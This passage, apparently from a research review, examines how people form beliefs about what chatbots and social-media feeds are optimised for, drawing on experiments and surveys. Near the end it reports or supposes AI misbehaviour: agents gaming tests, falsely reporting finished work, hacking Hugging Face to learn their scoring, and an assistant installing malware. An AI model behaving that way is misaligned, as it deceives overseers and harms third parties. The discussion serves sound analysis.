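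Half of the students said they had seen everyday chatbots contradict themselves to agree with a user. Knowing that assistants can be sycophantic evidently doesn't ensure that people will spot it. Some students treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign, but Bo and colleagues varied only agreement, not praise, so that clue was missing. One student said that wrong answers are easy to catch in a field you know well, but that in this one "I can't really tell". People tend to ask for help with things they don't know well, so they will often be in the same position.

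The sample was small, and the sycophantic chatbot endorsed errors more consistently than a commercial product might. People could also find the pattern easier to see after using a chatbot for longer. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that the Reddit discussions reflect what most users notice, since people who hadn't caught ChatGPT flattering them would have had nothing to post.

### "It wants to keep me talking"

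Suppose a woman asks an assistant late at night whether she was right to quarrel with her sister. It tells her that her feelings make perfect sense and offers to help her write a message. She accepts, they discuss the wording, and an hour later she is still talking to it. She concludes that it wants to keep her talking. She may be right about the effect, since she stayed longer than she meant to, but she could be wrong about the cause in several ways.

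Her theory would be right about the training target if developers had rewarded the assistant for long conversations. But they might have rewarded it only for answers that raters liked. If raters like sympathy and an offer of further help, the assistant will learn to provide both, and conversations may grow longer even though nobody measured their length. The offer might also come from a standing instruction to suggest a next step, or the company might have tested several versions and released the one people used most.

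The public evidence does not settle which of these is closest for ChatGPT. Some Reddit users nonetheless treated its habit of closing with "Would you like me to..." as proof that OpenAI had designed it to maximize engagement, though the habit could also be simple politeness.

How much a company gains from long conversations depends on the product. A subscriber who chats all day costs more to serve than one who asks a question a week, though she may be less likely to cancel. If advertising funds the service, each further exchange is another chance to show an ad, and Shi and colleagues cite reports of trials that placed "sponsored follow-up questions" inside AI search conversations. The suspicion that a company wants long conversations is therefore more plausible for a service that relies on advertising or emotional attachment than for one that an employer buys for its staff.

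If an assistant had learned to prolong conversations by pleasing people, a rule against rewarding it for the time people spend with it would change nothing. Training it to be more candid might help, but the problem could return if the company kept choosing whichever version people used most.

The woman could find out something about the assistant's learned goal by telling it she wants to go to bed. An assistant that had learned to please her would probably wish her good night, while one that had learned to prolong conversations would be more likely to ask another question. Either assistant might give either reply on a given night, so one reply wouldn't settle it. A consistent pattern over many such conversations would be real evidence of the goal, but wouldn't show whether anyone at the company had intended it.

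## Does explaining a system change what people believe about it?

Explaining a system changes what people believe about it, and in some experiments a sentence or two was enough. Whether an explanation raises or lowers people's trust depends largely on whether the system had already surprised them. People also accept false descriptions, including those of a chatbot's motives, which they can't easily check.

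### Correcting a wrong theory

The FeedVis interface in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* gave Facebook users visible hints that helped them form new theories, but it did not show which theories were right. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, could check people's theories because they had built the system themselves. Their "E-meter" rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is as the user types. It assigns weights to 600 words that best predicted people's moods in an earlier project, then combines the weights of the ones that appear in the text. It ignores context, and its ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

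In their first experiment, 12 students wrote about a recent emotional experience. Half saw only a gauge that moved as they typed. The others also saw each word light up in a colour from green to red, according to the mood the E-meter associated with it. Only half of those who saw just the gauge figured out roughly how the system worked. One wondered whether it was responding to tone of voice or moving at random.

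When the researchers then showed these students the coloured words, much of the confusion disappeared. One student, who had called the E-meter inaccurate and untrustworthy, now saw that it had rated text about a best friend's arrest too positively because it counted the words "my best friend" as positive.

People can also learn how an algorithm makes more consequential decisions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), 199 people used different displays to study a university admissions algorithm. Interactive displays and displays of the algorithm's inner workings both improved their understanding.

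*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested several explanations of Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All of them made participants more aware of how the feed works, and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

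This is unsurprising if the experiment explained the feed only in general terms, as *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) reports. A woman who learns that Facebook ranks posts by predicted reactions knows that the feed is selective. But to judge whether leaving out her cousin's wedding photos was a mistake, she would need to know what the system predicted about her and whether the feed is meant to attract comments or keep her in touch with family.

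*Combating Fake News* recommends more detailed explanations, such as charts of a model's parameters, so that users can detect bias. But detail helps only if people can understand it, and Popowski and colleagues found that people struggle to predict what an algorithm will do when they cannot grasp it as a single concept.

### When explanations raise trust, and when they lower it

In Springer and Whittaker's second experiment, each of 41 people online saw either the gauge alone or the gauge with coloured words. People who saw only the gauge judged the E-meter accurate when its rating of how positive their writing was matched their own, and inaccurate when it didn't. The correlation between mismatch and perceived accuracy was −0.90. Among people who saw the coloured words it was −0.18, which is not significantly different from zero.

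When coloured words showed how the E-meter had reached its overall rating, people who strongly disagreed with the rating thought better of the E-meter, while people who agreed with the rating thought worse of it because they noticed errors along the way. One participant, for example, had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the E-meter treated "thrilled" as very positive.

The paper's title quotes a student in the first experiment who had assumed that the E-meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words. This theory was roughly right, though it left out the different weights, and an accurate explanation made the student doubt it.

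In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied trust where people had more at stake. Learners on an online course graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three displays. The first showed only the final grade, with a sentence attributing it to their peers. The second also included a short explanation of the adjustment. The third included that explanation, the original grades and how the software had changed them.

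Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as disappointing if it was more than two points below the one the learner had given their own essay.

| What learners saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after a grade about as expected |
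|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an account of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same account, plus the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system as much as satisfied ones when they read an explanation of how their grades were adjusted, but less when they also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

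The gap between disappointed and satisfied learners closed partly because satisfied learners who read the account scored 0.48 lower than those who saw only a grade. But Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency on satisfied learners, and the exact differences are uncertain because the cells of the table average only 17 people each. The score also combines trust with self-reported understanding, which an explanation might raise directly.

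Both experiments suggest that explanations reassure people when a system has surprised them. The results differ for people who were already content, perhaps because the E-meter's coloured words revealed individual errors, while Kizilcec's explanation of the grading did not.

People may also want more detail than they turn out to like. In Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), 100 people tried both versions of the E-meter. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Some found the constant feedback distracting. So when people ask for more transparency in a survey, their answers are a poor guide to how they will react to it.

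Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result. The E-meter did ignore context, so people who lost confidence when they discovered this had learned something true. But a company has a commercial reason to prefer explanations that reassure customers. Springer and Whittaker suggest that consumer products might benefit from explanations that build confidence and hide some of the complexity, though they add that designers need to expose and counteract users' false assumptions.

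### Telling people what a chatbot wants

None of these experiments changed what people believed about a system's motives. An experiment by researchers at MIT and Arizona State University, which MIT News describes in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, did, using a mental health support chatbot. The researchers randomly divided 310 people into three groups. They told one group that the chatbot had benevolent intentions and cared about their well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and the third that it had no motives.

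Participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Half of each group used a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s. The description a person was given was unrelated to which chatbot they used.

| What the researchers said about the chatbot | Participants who came to believe it |
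|---|---|
| It cares about you | 88% |
| It has no motives | 79% |
| It is manipulative | 44% |

People in the "caring" group also rated their chatbots' mental health advice more highly. The description made more difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so people were not simply repeating what they had heard. GPT-3's replies were more fluent, which may have made them easier than ELIZA's to interpret as caring or scheming.

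More than half of the people in the "manipulative" group rejected what the researchers told them, and the percentages fit three explanations. People may have compared the warning with the chatbot's behaviour and found no sign of malice. MIT News suggests that they may look for the good in an AI system as they do in one another. Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers, thought the warning had prompted people to form their own opinions.

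The description also affected the conversations. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too, while conversations with people who thought it was manipulative became more negative. The difference grew as they talked. A belief about a chatbot's motives can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. This is a problem when ChatGPT users test whether it is flattering them, as some do, because a suspicious user and a trusting one may get different replies from the same model. Sending identical messages in new conversations would avoid the problem, but few people talk to an assistant that way.

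### Machine, tool or companion

Most people hear about AI from articles, advertisements and videos, which seldom describe a chatbot's motives so bluntly. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested subtler messages. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. All three explained that language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described their uses, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

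Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own from it. For a group of capacities the researchers labelled "emotional", which included having intentions, the average was 2.15 among those viewers and 1.62 among everyone else, so most people gave these capacities low ratings even after seeing the companion video.

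The machine and tool videos made people surer of their views about a model's mental capacities without noticeably changing those views. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall. Participants rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, much higher, but explaining how a model generates text did not lower those ratings either. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their answers than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of seven).

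Trust in a model's answers was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. People can evidently think of a language model as more like a person and still doubt its answers.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. They also asked participants eight obscure factual questions, such as whether you can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and gave them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But people who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants. Learning about how a model produces text may have made them a little more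 alert to its errors.

These videos resemble a very short AI literacy lesson, but they did not teach viewers to distinguish a company's aim from a model's training target or learned goal. The ratings covered whether a model can have intentions, not what it might be trying to achieve. To test a lesson about objectives, researchers would have to ask people before and after the lesson what developers reward an assistant for, and whether that matches what the company wants.

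### Do people learn from explanations or just believe them?

An explanation might inform people, or it might give them a new story that they accept on trust. These experiments contain evidence of both.

People learned from the E-meter's coloured words because they could compare each colour with a sentence they had written themselves, and some found real flaws that way. By contrast, Kizilcec's account of the grading mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", and few learners could have checked that the adjustment worked as described or made their own grades fairer. The plain statement that the software corrected for harsh graders probably reassured them, though they had to take it on trust.

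The MIT experiment is the clearest case of people believing what they are told about a system's motives. Three groups used the same chatbots, which were described as caring to one group, manipulative to another and without motives to the third. These descriptions could not all be true, yet most people in two of the groups accepted the one they heard. Only 44% of those told the chatbots were manipulative believed it, so acceptance has limits, but this doesn't show that people can tell true descriptions from false ones, since they may just prefer pleasant ones.

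Vaccaro and colleagues found that feed settings can raise satisfaction even when they don't work, but a retest by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a much smaller effect. The retest involved 762 people from a representative panel of US households. Some participants could move a slider that supposedly controlled how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were but actually shuffled them. The slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it.

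People seem to learn from an explanation when they can compare it with something they see, and to rely on trust when they can't. They usually can't when the explanation is about a system's purpose.

Such trust can be misplaced. Facebook users can click "why am I seeing this?" for an explanation of why they were shown a particular advertisement. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* reports that researchers who ran their own advertising campaigns to test these explanations found them often incomplete and sometimes misleading. A user who relied on them could feel more satisfied without being better informed.

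### From a changed belief to a demand

None of these experiments tested whether changing people's beliefs about a system changed what they asked for. They measured understanding, trust, satisfaction, ratings or agreement with an assistant's answers. The MIT participants came closest to making a consumer's choice because they had to consider whether to recommend the chatbot, but the researchers did not offer them a better one or ask what they would want changed. Many of the Facebook users who saw FeedVis later tried to influence their own feeds, which is different from asking Facebook to change what it ranks for.

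An explanation could plausibly strengthen or weaken people's demand for better-aligned AI. For example, a learner who accepts that the software has corrected for harsh graders has less reason to ask for a new grade, whether or not the correction worked. But someone who discovers that the E-meter scores "not thrilled" as positive knows what to ask its designers to fix.

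## Do beliefs about feeds carry over to more capable AI?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people apply their beliefs about feeds to more advanced AI. Experiments show that people who learn that one AI system failed think worse of other systems, and campaigners have compared AI with social media since at least 2023. Two common beliefs about feeds, that the company's interests differ from the user's and that the system is optimized to increase a number, also hold for more capable AI, such as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A third, that someone designed the system to behave as it does, is less reliable, because a system can learn a goal that nobody chose.

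### Do people think of feeds when they think of AI?

No published study appears to have asked the same people what their feeds are trying to do and what they expect advanced AI to try to do. Researchers would need both answers to find out whether beliefs carry over. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on public attitudes, mainly from North America and Europe, and identified six themes, including worry about jobs and support for regulation. None of the themes is about beliefs that people bring from social media. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, link Americans' concern about AI to their experience with chatbots, trust in science, gender, and preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation. They don't list beliefs about feeds among the key factors, but their survey could have found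 such a link only if it asked about those beliefs.

People draw on many sources when they describe AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed comments from a nationally representative American panel in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some people described AI as a tool for improving life, some called it a Pandora's box, and others mentioned particular uses or science fiction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and found 20 dominant ones. The metaphors and the attitudes they implied explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. But someone who calls AI a thief may be thinking of artists whose work it copies rather than a feed that wastes her time.

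In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), 330 Americans recorded their hopes and fears on an interactive website, and a central fear was that AI would get out of control. Few people talk about their feeds that way. They complain that Facebook hides their friends' posts or that Instagram is trying to get them to shop, which assumes that someone is in control. The fear of losing control probably has other origins, and decades of films about murderous computers are an obvious candidate.

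People also judge AI by comparing it with humans. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), they treat an AI's failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it performs badly overall, although it may still do well on other tasks. A person who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may therefore doubt that AI could ever be dangerous, whatever she thinks of her feed.

Some people make the comparison with social media themselves, like the Reddit user who thought ChatGPT flattered people for the same reason that social networks hold their attention. Others compare AI with different products. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) describes anti-AI activists who point to the metaverse, the virtual world on which Meta spent billions, as a grand prediction that didn't come true. The metaverse comparison suggests that AI is overhyped, while the comparison with feeds suggests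 that it will be powerful and serve someone else.

### Trust in AI and trust in social media

In late 2024, more Americans trusted AI than trusted social media. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence* reports that 47% had at least a fair amount of confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 39% for social media and 42% for Congress. The survey covered 4,767 adults, according to Search Engine Journal's *Public Trust In AI Surpasses Social Media, Rutgers Study Finds*.

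Totals like these can't show whether people apply their distrust of social media to AI, because the same two percentages fit very different patterns among individuals. These calculations for 100 people illustrate the problem.

| If trust in the two were | Trust both | Trust only AI | Trust only social media | Trust neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As closely linked as possible | 39 | 8 | 0 | 53 |
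| Unrelated | 18 | 29 | 21 | 32 |
| As opposed as possible | 0 | 47 | 39 | 14 |

In the first row, everyone who distrusts AI also distrusts social media. Even that pattern wouldn't prove that one attitude caused the other, since some people distrust most institutions. We also can't tell from someone's level of trust what they think a system is for. A person may distrust AI because she thinks it is incompetent, and social media because she thinks the companies that run it are greedy.

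The result also depends on the question. In a 2025 survey covered by GovTech, the communications firm Proof Strategies asked 1,501 American adults about reliable information rather than the public interest. It found that 37% trusted AI searches and 41% trusted YouTube, the most trusted social platform. AI's lead over social media in the Rutgers survey may therefore not extend to every platform or kind of trust.

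*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults by Rutgers researchers in July 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was almost unchanged at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Beliefs about feeds could explain this only if they had also shifted in opposite directions in the two parties. It seems more likely that people were responding to politics.

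The same survey suggests that people judge AI partly by how much authority it has. Although 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. About a third would let it assist with hiring. People comfortable with today's assistants may therefore still object to more autonomous systems, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about feeds.

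### From one AI system to another

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people learn about one AI system and then judge others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as unemployment benefits and fraud detection. Participants who learned that an algorithm had failed expected another algorithm to fail too. They generalized less from one person's failure to another person.

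Longoni and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people see algorithms as outsiders, and outsiders tend to look alike. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far various humans and algorithms belonged to their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7. Humans averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four more experiments with the same general result but suggests a different reason, that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Whatever the reason, judging one algorithm by another's failure can be unfair. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so a fault in one agency's software is little evidence of a fault in another's.

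Those studies concern competence. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied wrongdoing, which is closer to the suspicion that a system works against its users. Participants read about a workplace assistant, either human or AI. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind.

In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad chatbot lowered opinions of chatbot assistants about as much as the bad human assistant lowered opinions of human assistants. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general or humans in general. This time, only the bad AI damaged the reputation of its whole group. Participants judged Ezal less harshly as an individual when it was an AI, so the wider damage did not come from greater anger at Ezal.

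If people lump AI systems together this readily, a bad experience with a feed could affect what they expect of an advanced agent. But this would happen only if they think of the feed as AI, and many may think of it simply as Facebook. The experiments also measured whether people expected other systems to fail or behave badly, not what they thought those systems were trying to do. Someone could become warier of every AI without believing that they are all trying to hold her attention.

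### Social media as "first contact"

Activists have explicitly connected feeds to advanced AI. The most influential version comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that first campaigned against addictive design in social media. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris says his move into AI began in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called him and Raskin.

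That March they set out the argument in a *New York Times* article with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote that "social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." In their account, the AI in feeds was primitive and only chose among posts that people had written, yet by selecting for reactions it divided society and harmed mental health. By the time everyone knew this, so many institutions depended on social media that it was too late to fix it. They called language models the "second contact" and argued that these are more powerful because they create content as well as selecting it, so society should act before it comes to depend on them.

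The essay is broadly right about what feeds select for, but its claim that they "unraveled democracy" goes well beyond the evidence. The evidence shows that feeds contain angrier posts and have some effect on political views, but results on polarization are mixed. The argument about timing needs only the weaker premise that companies are reluctant to change a profitable system once millions of people use it.

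In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called the AI behind social media "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". "Misaligned" is fair if it means that the system's target did not match what users valued. But "went rogue" is misleading because it suggests that the system learned a goal different from its target. A feed that maximizes predicted engagement is doing what its engineers trained it to do, even though they chose the target badly.

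Within weeks of the essay, the sociologist Mark Carrigan raised another objection in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (2023), which was that Harris and Raskin discussed the race between companies but not the political economy of the technology industry. An audience could conclude that engineers had made an innocent mistake with engagement, when the business model gave their employers a reason not to fix it.

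The comparison has since spread well beyond the people who first made it. In *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Often Rhymes*, the conservative campaign group Concerned Women for America lists harms that chatbots share with social media, such as isolation and dangerous health advice, and warns Congress not to repeat the mistake it made with social media. After the American midterm elections, Reisman (2026) called in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* for campaigners to stop working on the two technologies separately.

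In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) draws a narrower lesson from social media about how companies behave when nobody can check them. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were starting to give outside researchers access to internal data. American law did not require companies to give this access, so they could withdraw it whenever they liked. The lesson holds even if chatbots and feeds work in entirely different ways.

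These views come from people who campaign or write about technology, so they show that the argument is circulating, but not that ordinary users have adopted it. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of TikTok and YouTube videos by Free Systems, found that the videos focus on immediate and personal aspects of AI much more than the elite debate does.

### Does the comparison mislead?

Critics of comparing AI to social media say the two harm people in different ways. Hinduja (2026), who studies cyberbullying, argues in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* that the main danger to children on social media is other people, such as bullies and predators, whereas a conversation with an AI assistant involves no other person. He makes an exception for companion apps, which simulate a relationship. But his own example of Adam Raine shows that assistants and companion apps are hard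 to separate. Raine, a teenager who died, reportedly began by asking ChatGPT about homework and over months came to confide in it.

This is a good objection to applying rules about strangers to homework software. But it doesn't address Harris and Raskin's complaint, which was about how feeds choose posts. A feed can favour infuriating posts even if nobody on it intends to harm the reader, and an assistant can learn to flatter its user with no other person involved.

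The political effects may differ too. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* discusses an article that compares social media to the printing press, because both amplified radical voices. The article compares chatbots to radio and television, which favoured experts and elites. If that is right, people who expect AI to make politics angrier, as feeds did, could be preparing for the wrong problem. Chatbots still might not serve their users well, since a system that repeats expert opinion on vaccines can also praise a user's terrible business plan.

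The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects the lesson that governments should have regulated social media sooner. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) calls the comparison a "false equivalency" and argues that lawmakers 20 years ago could hardly have agreed on what a better social media would look like, since people still disagree about, for instance, whether platforms should remove more controversial posts or fewer. That is a reasonable doubt about early regulation, but companies' interests can conflict with their users' whether or not legislators know what to do about it.

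*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) argues that the analogy between social media and generative AI is imperfect but still useful to regulators. Users can treat their beliefs about feeds the same way, since a belief may hold for advanced AI even if most of the comparison does not.

### "The company's interest is not mine"

This belief about the company's aim carries over well because it depends on who owns a system and how they make money, not on how the system works. A feed's owner profits from advertising. The owner of an agent that books travel might profit from subscriptions or from hotel commissions, and commissions would give it a reason to favour the hotels that pay them. This conflict could also harm the user more than a feed's choice of what she sees, because the agent can spend her money.

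Narrower versions of the belief carry over less well. "They want to keep me scrolling" makes little sense for an agent whose maker charges a fixed price for each finished task, since the company gains if the agent finishes quickly. It may gain even more if the agent cuts corners that the customer won't notice. But the company and the customer also share some interests, because people stop paying for an agent that books the wrong flights. The belief therefore gives users a reason to check how a company earns its money, but they can't use it to predict what the system will do.

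### "It chases a number instead of what I need"

This belief is about the training target, so it extends to any system that developers train by scoring its results. Human raters often score assistants' answers, and automatic checks may score agents' work, for example by running a program against a set of tests. A programming agent could pass by writing a program that works or one that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. If the score depends only on the tests, training rewards both equally.

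The belief matters more as systems become more capable. A feed has few ways to raise its score because it can only choose and order posts. An agent that can write code, search the internet and use other software has many more, including some that its developers haven't thought of.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a stark version of this warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A Facebook user who thinks her feed is built to get comments rather than to help her understands the first part of that worry, but she probably hasn't concluded from it that the risk of an AI takeover is high.

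The belief that "it chases a number" can still be wrong if taken literally, because a system may learn a goal that differs from its training target. One game-playing agent was trained to reach a coin but learned to head for the end of the level instead.

### "Someone designed it to do this"

This belief is often roughly right about feeds. Facebook's staff decided that comments should count for more than likes, and X's engineers set how much a reply counts. But it can be wrong even about feeds, since a system optimized for clicks could favour disgusting advertisements without anyone having decided that it should.

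The belief that a system does what its company told it to do is a worse guide to capable AI than to feeds, because developers do not write a capable system's goals into it line by line. They choose the training data, rewards and instructions, then have to test how the resulting model behaves. Suppose an agent tells a user that it has finished a job when it hasn't. She may conclude that the company told it to lie. But if the agent learned that reports of success earn high scores, the company may never have given such an instruction, and a promise not to give one would not fix the problem. She would do better to ask how the company tests for false reports. The company could still be at fault for releasing the agent, just as a manufacturer can be at fault for a defect that nobody intended.

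Specialists disagree about whether future systems will have goals of their own. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The survey questions also cover more than whether an AI can learn an unintended goal, which the game-playing agent did without any drive to preserve itself.

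Unlike the belief that a company is scheming, the public's fear of AI getting out of control allows for behaviour that nobody chose. But films usually depict such an AI as hostile and self-aware. An AI can pursue the wrong goal without being either, so people who watch for malice could miss a polite, useful agent that is wrong about what it is supposed to achieve.

### Which belief would have predicted the Hugging Face hack?

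A recent case allows a rough test of all three beliefs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents broke rules mainly to learn how they were scored.

Someone who believed only that OpenAI's interests differ from hers would have expected its agents to benefit the company at her expense, but the hack brought OpenAI no obvious benefit. Someone who believed that the company designs everything its systems do would have looked for the person who ordered the hack.

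"It chases a number" comes closest, because it directs attention to the scoring. But a user who gets this belief from her feed pictures software that picks posts likely to attract comments. She has no reason to imagine it breaking into another company's computers to find out how the comments are counted. The belief would have suggested the agents' motive, but not the method that made them dangerous to people who had never used them.

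## Do people choose the systems they say they want?

People often choose something different from what they say they want. They click on posts they would leave out of an ideal feed, and many who ask for personal advice prefer an assistant that takes their side. But their choices don't reliably show what they value, because acting on a considered preference often takes effort or requires information they lack.

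### Staying longer and benefiting less

A feed can hold people's attention while doing them less and less good, even if the company that runs it only wants them to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how, using a mathematical model in which each user has two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current post, while "system 2" is deliberate and looks ahead. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but whenever a post appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

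| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of a post to system 2, until she has had enough | 2 |
| W | Value of what she could be doing instead | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more | 0.8 |
| p | Chance that a post appeals to system 1 ("moreishness") | Varies |

Each post gives her a net benefit of v − W until system 2 is satisfied, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average. She would then like to leave, but she stays as long as the posts keep appealing to system 1, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. She gets nothing from these extra posts and loses W on each.

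expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With the illustrative values above, making the feed more tempting has these effects:

| p | Posts viewed | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises any further, system 2 expects a loss and she stops opening the app, so her viewing drops from ten posts to none. If the company had left p at 0 and raised q to 8/9 by finding posts that stay interesting for longer, she would again view nine posts, but her benefit would be 9 instead of 1. A company that measured only the length of her visits could not tell these two feeds apart.

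In this model, the company has a good aim but targets time spent, which is a poor proxy for it. If a user regrets an hour of scrolling, the feed has served her badly, but she would be wrong to conclude that the company meant to waste her time. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out advertising revenue, which real companies also want.

The model implies that opening or deleting an app is better evidence of someone's considered preferences than scrolling is. But when p is 0.8, the user still gains a little from each visit, so she keeps coming back to a feed that could serve her much better. She would switch to a better feed only if one existed and she knew about it.

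The model is theoretical, and it makes a value judgement by treating system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Tempting content is also not always bad, because if more tempting posts are also more valuable to system 2, the time people spend and the benefit they get can rise together up to a point.

### Building a feed for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young Americans clicked on with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. A participant counted as having a gap if they had interacted with low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none.

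Of the 38 people who took this test, 34 showed a gap. The threshold was generous, since an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. The participants included in the analysis gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not click on or otherwise react to them more.

The researchers interviewed only people who had shown a gap, and analysed interviews with 20 of them, aged 19 to 24. Each participant chose one of three fictional people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built that person an ideal feed from 15 posts. The interviewer then showed the participant a feed that ranked posts by their original engagement.

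Participants put trustworthy sources nearer the top of their feeds, which resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, which one called a "war zone".

Participants explained the difference in three ways: controversial posts attract more reactions, platforms make money from those reactions, and the most opinionated users react the most, so the algorithm amplifies what they like. These explanations are closer to a belief about a training target than most folk theories of feeds are. But the researchers had labelled the comparison feed "Engagement-max Feed", which gave participants a strong hint.

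Four people built feeds that looked more like the engagement ranking. Two did this on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. So people can fail to choose what they value because they can't recognize it.

Participants may also have made more high-minded choices for a fictional person than they would for themselves, and none of them had to use the feed they built.

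### Changing one's own feed

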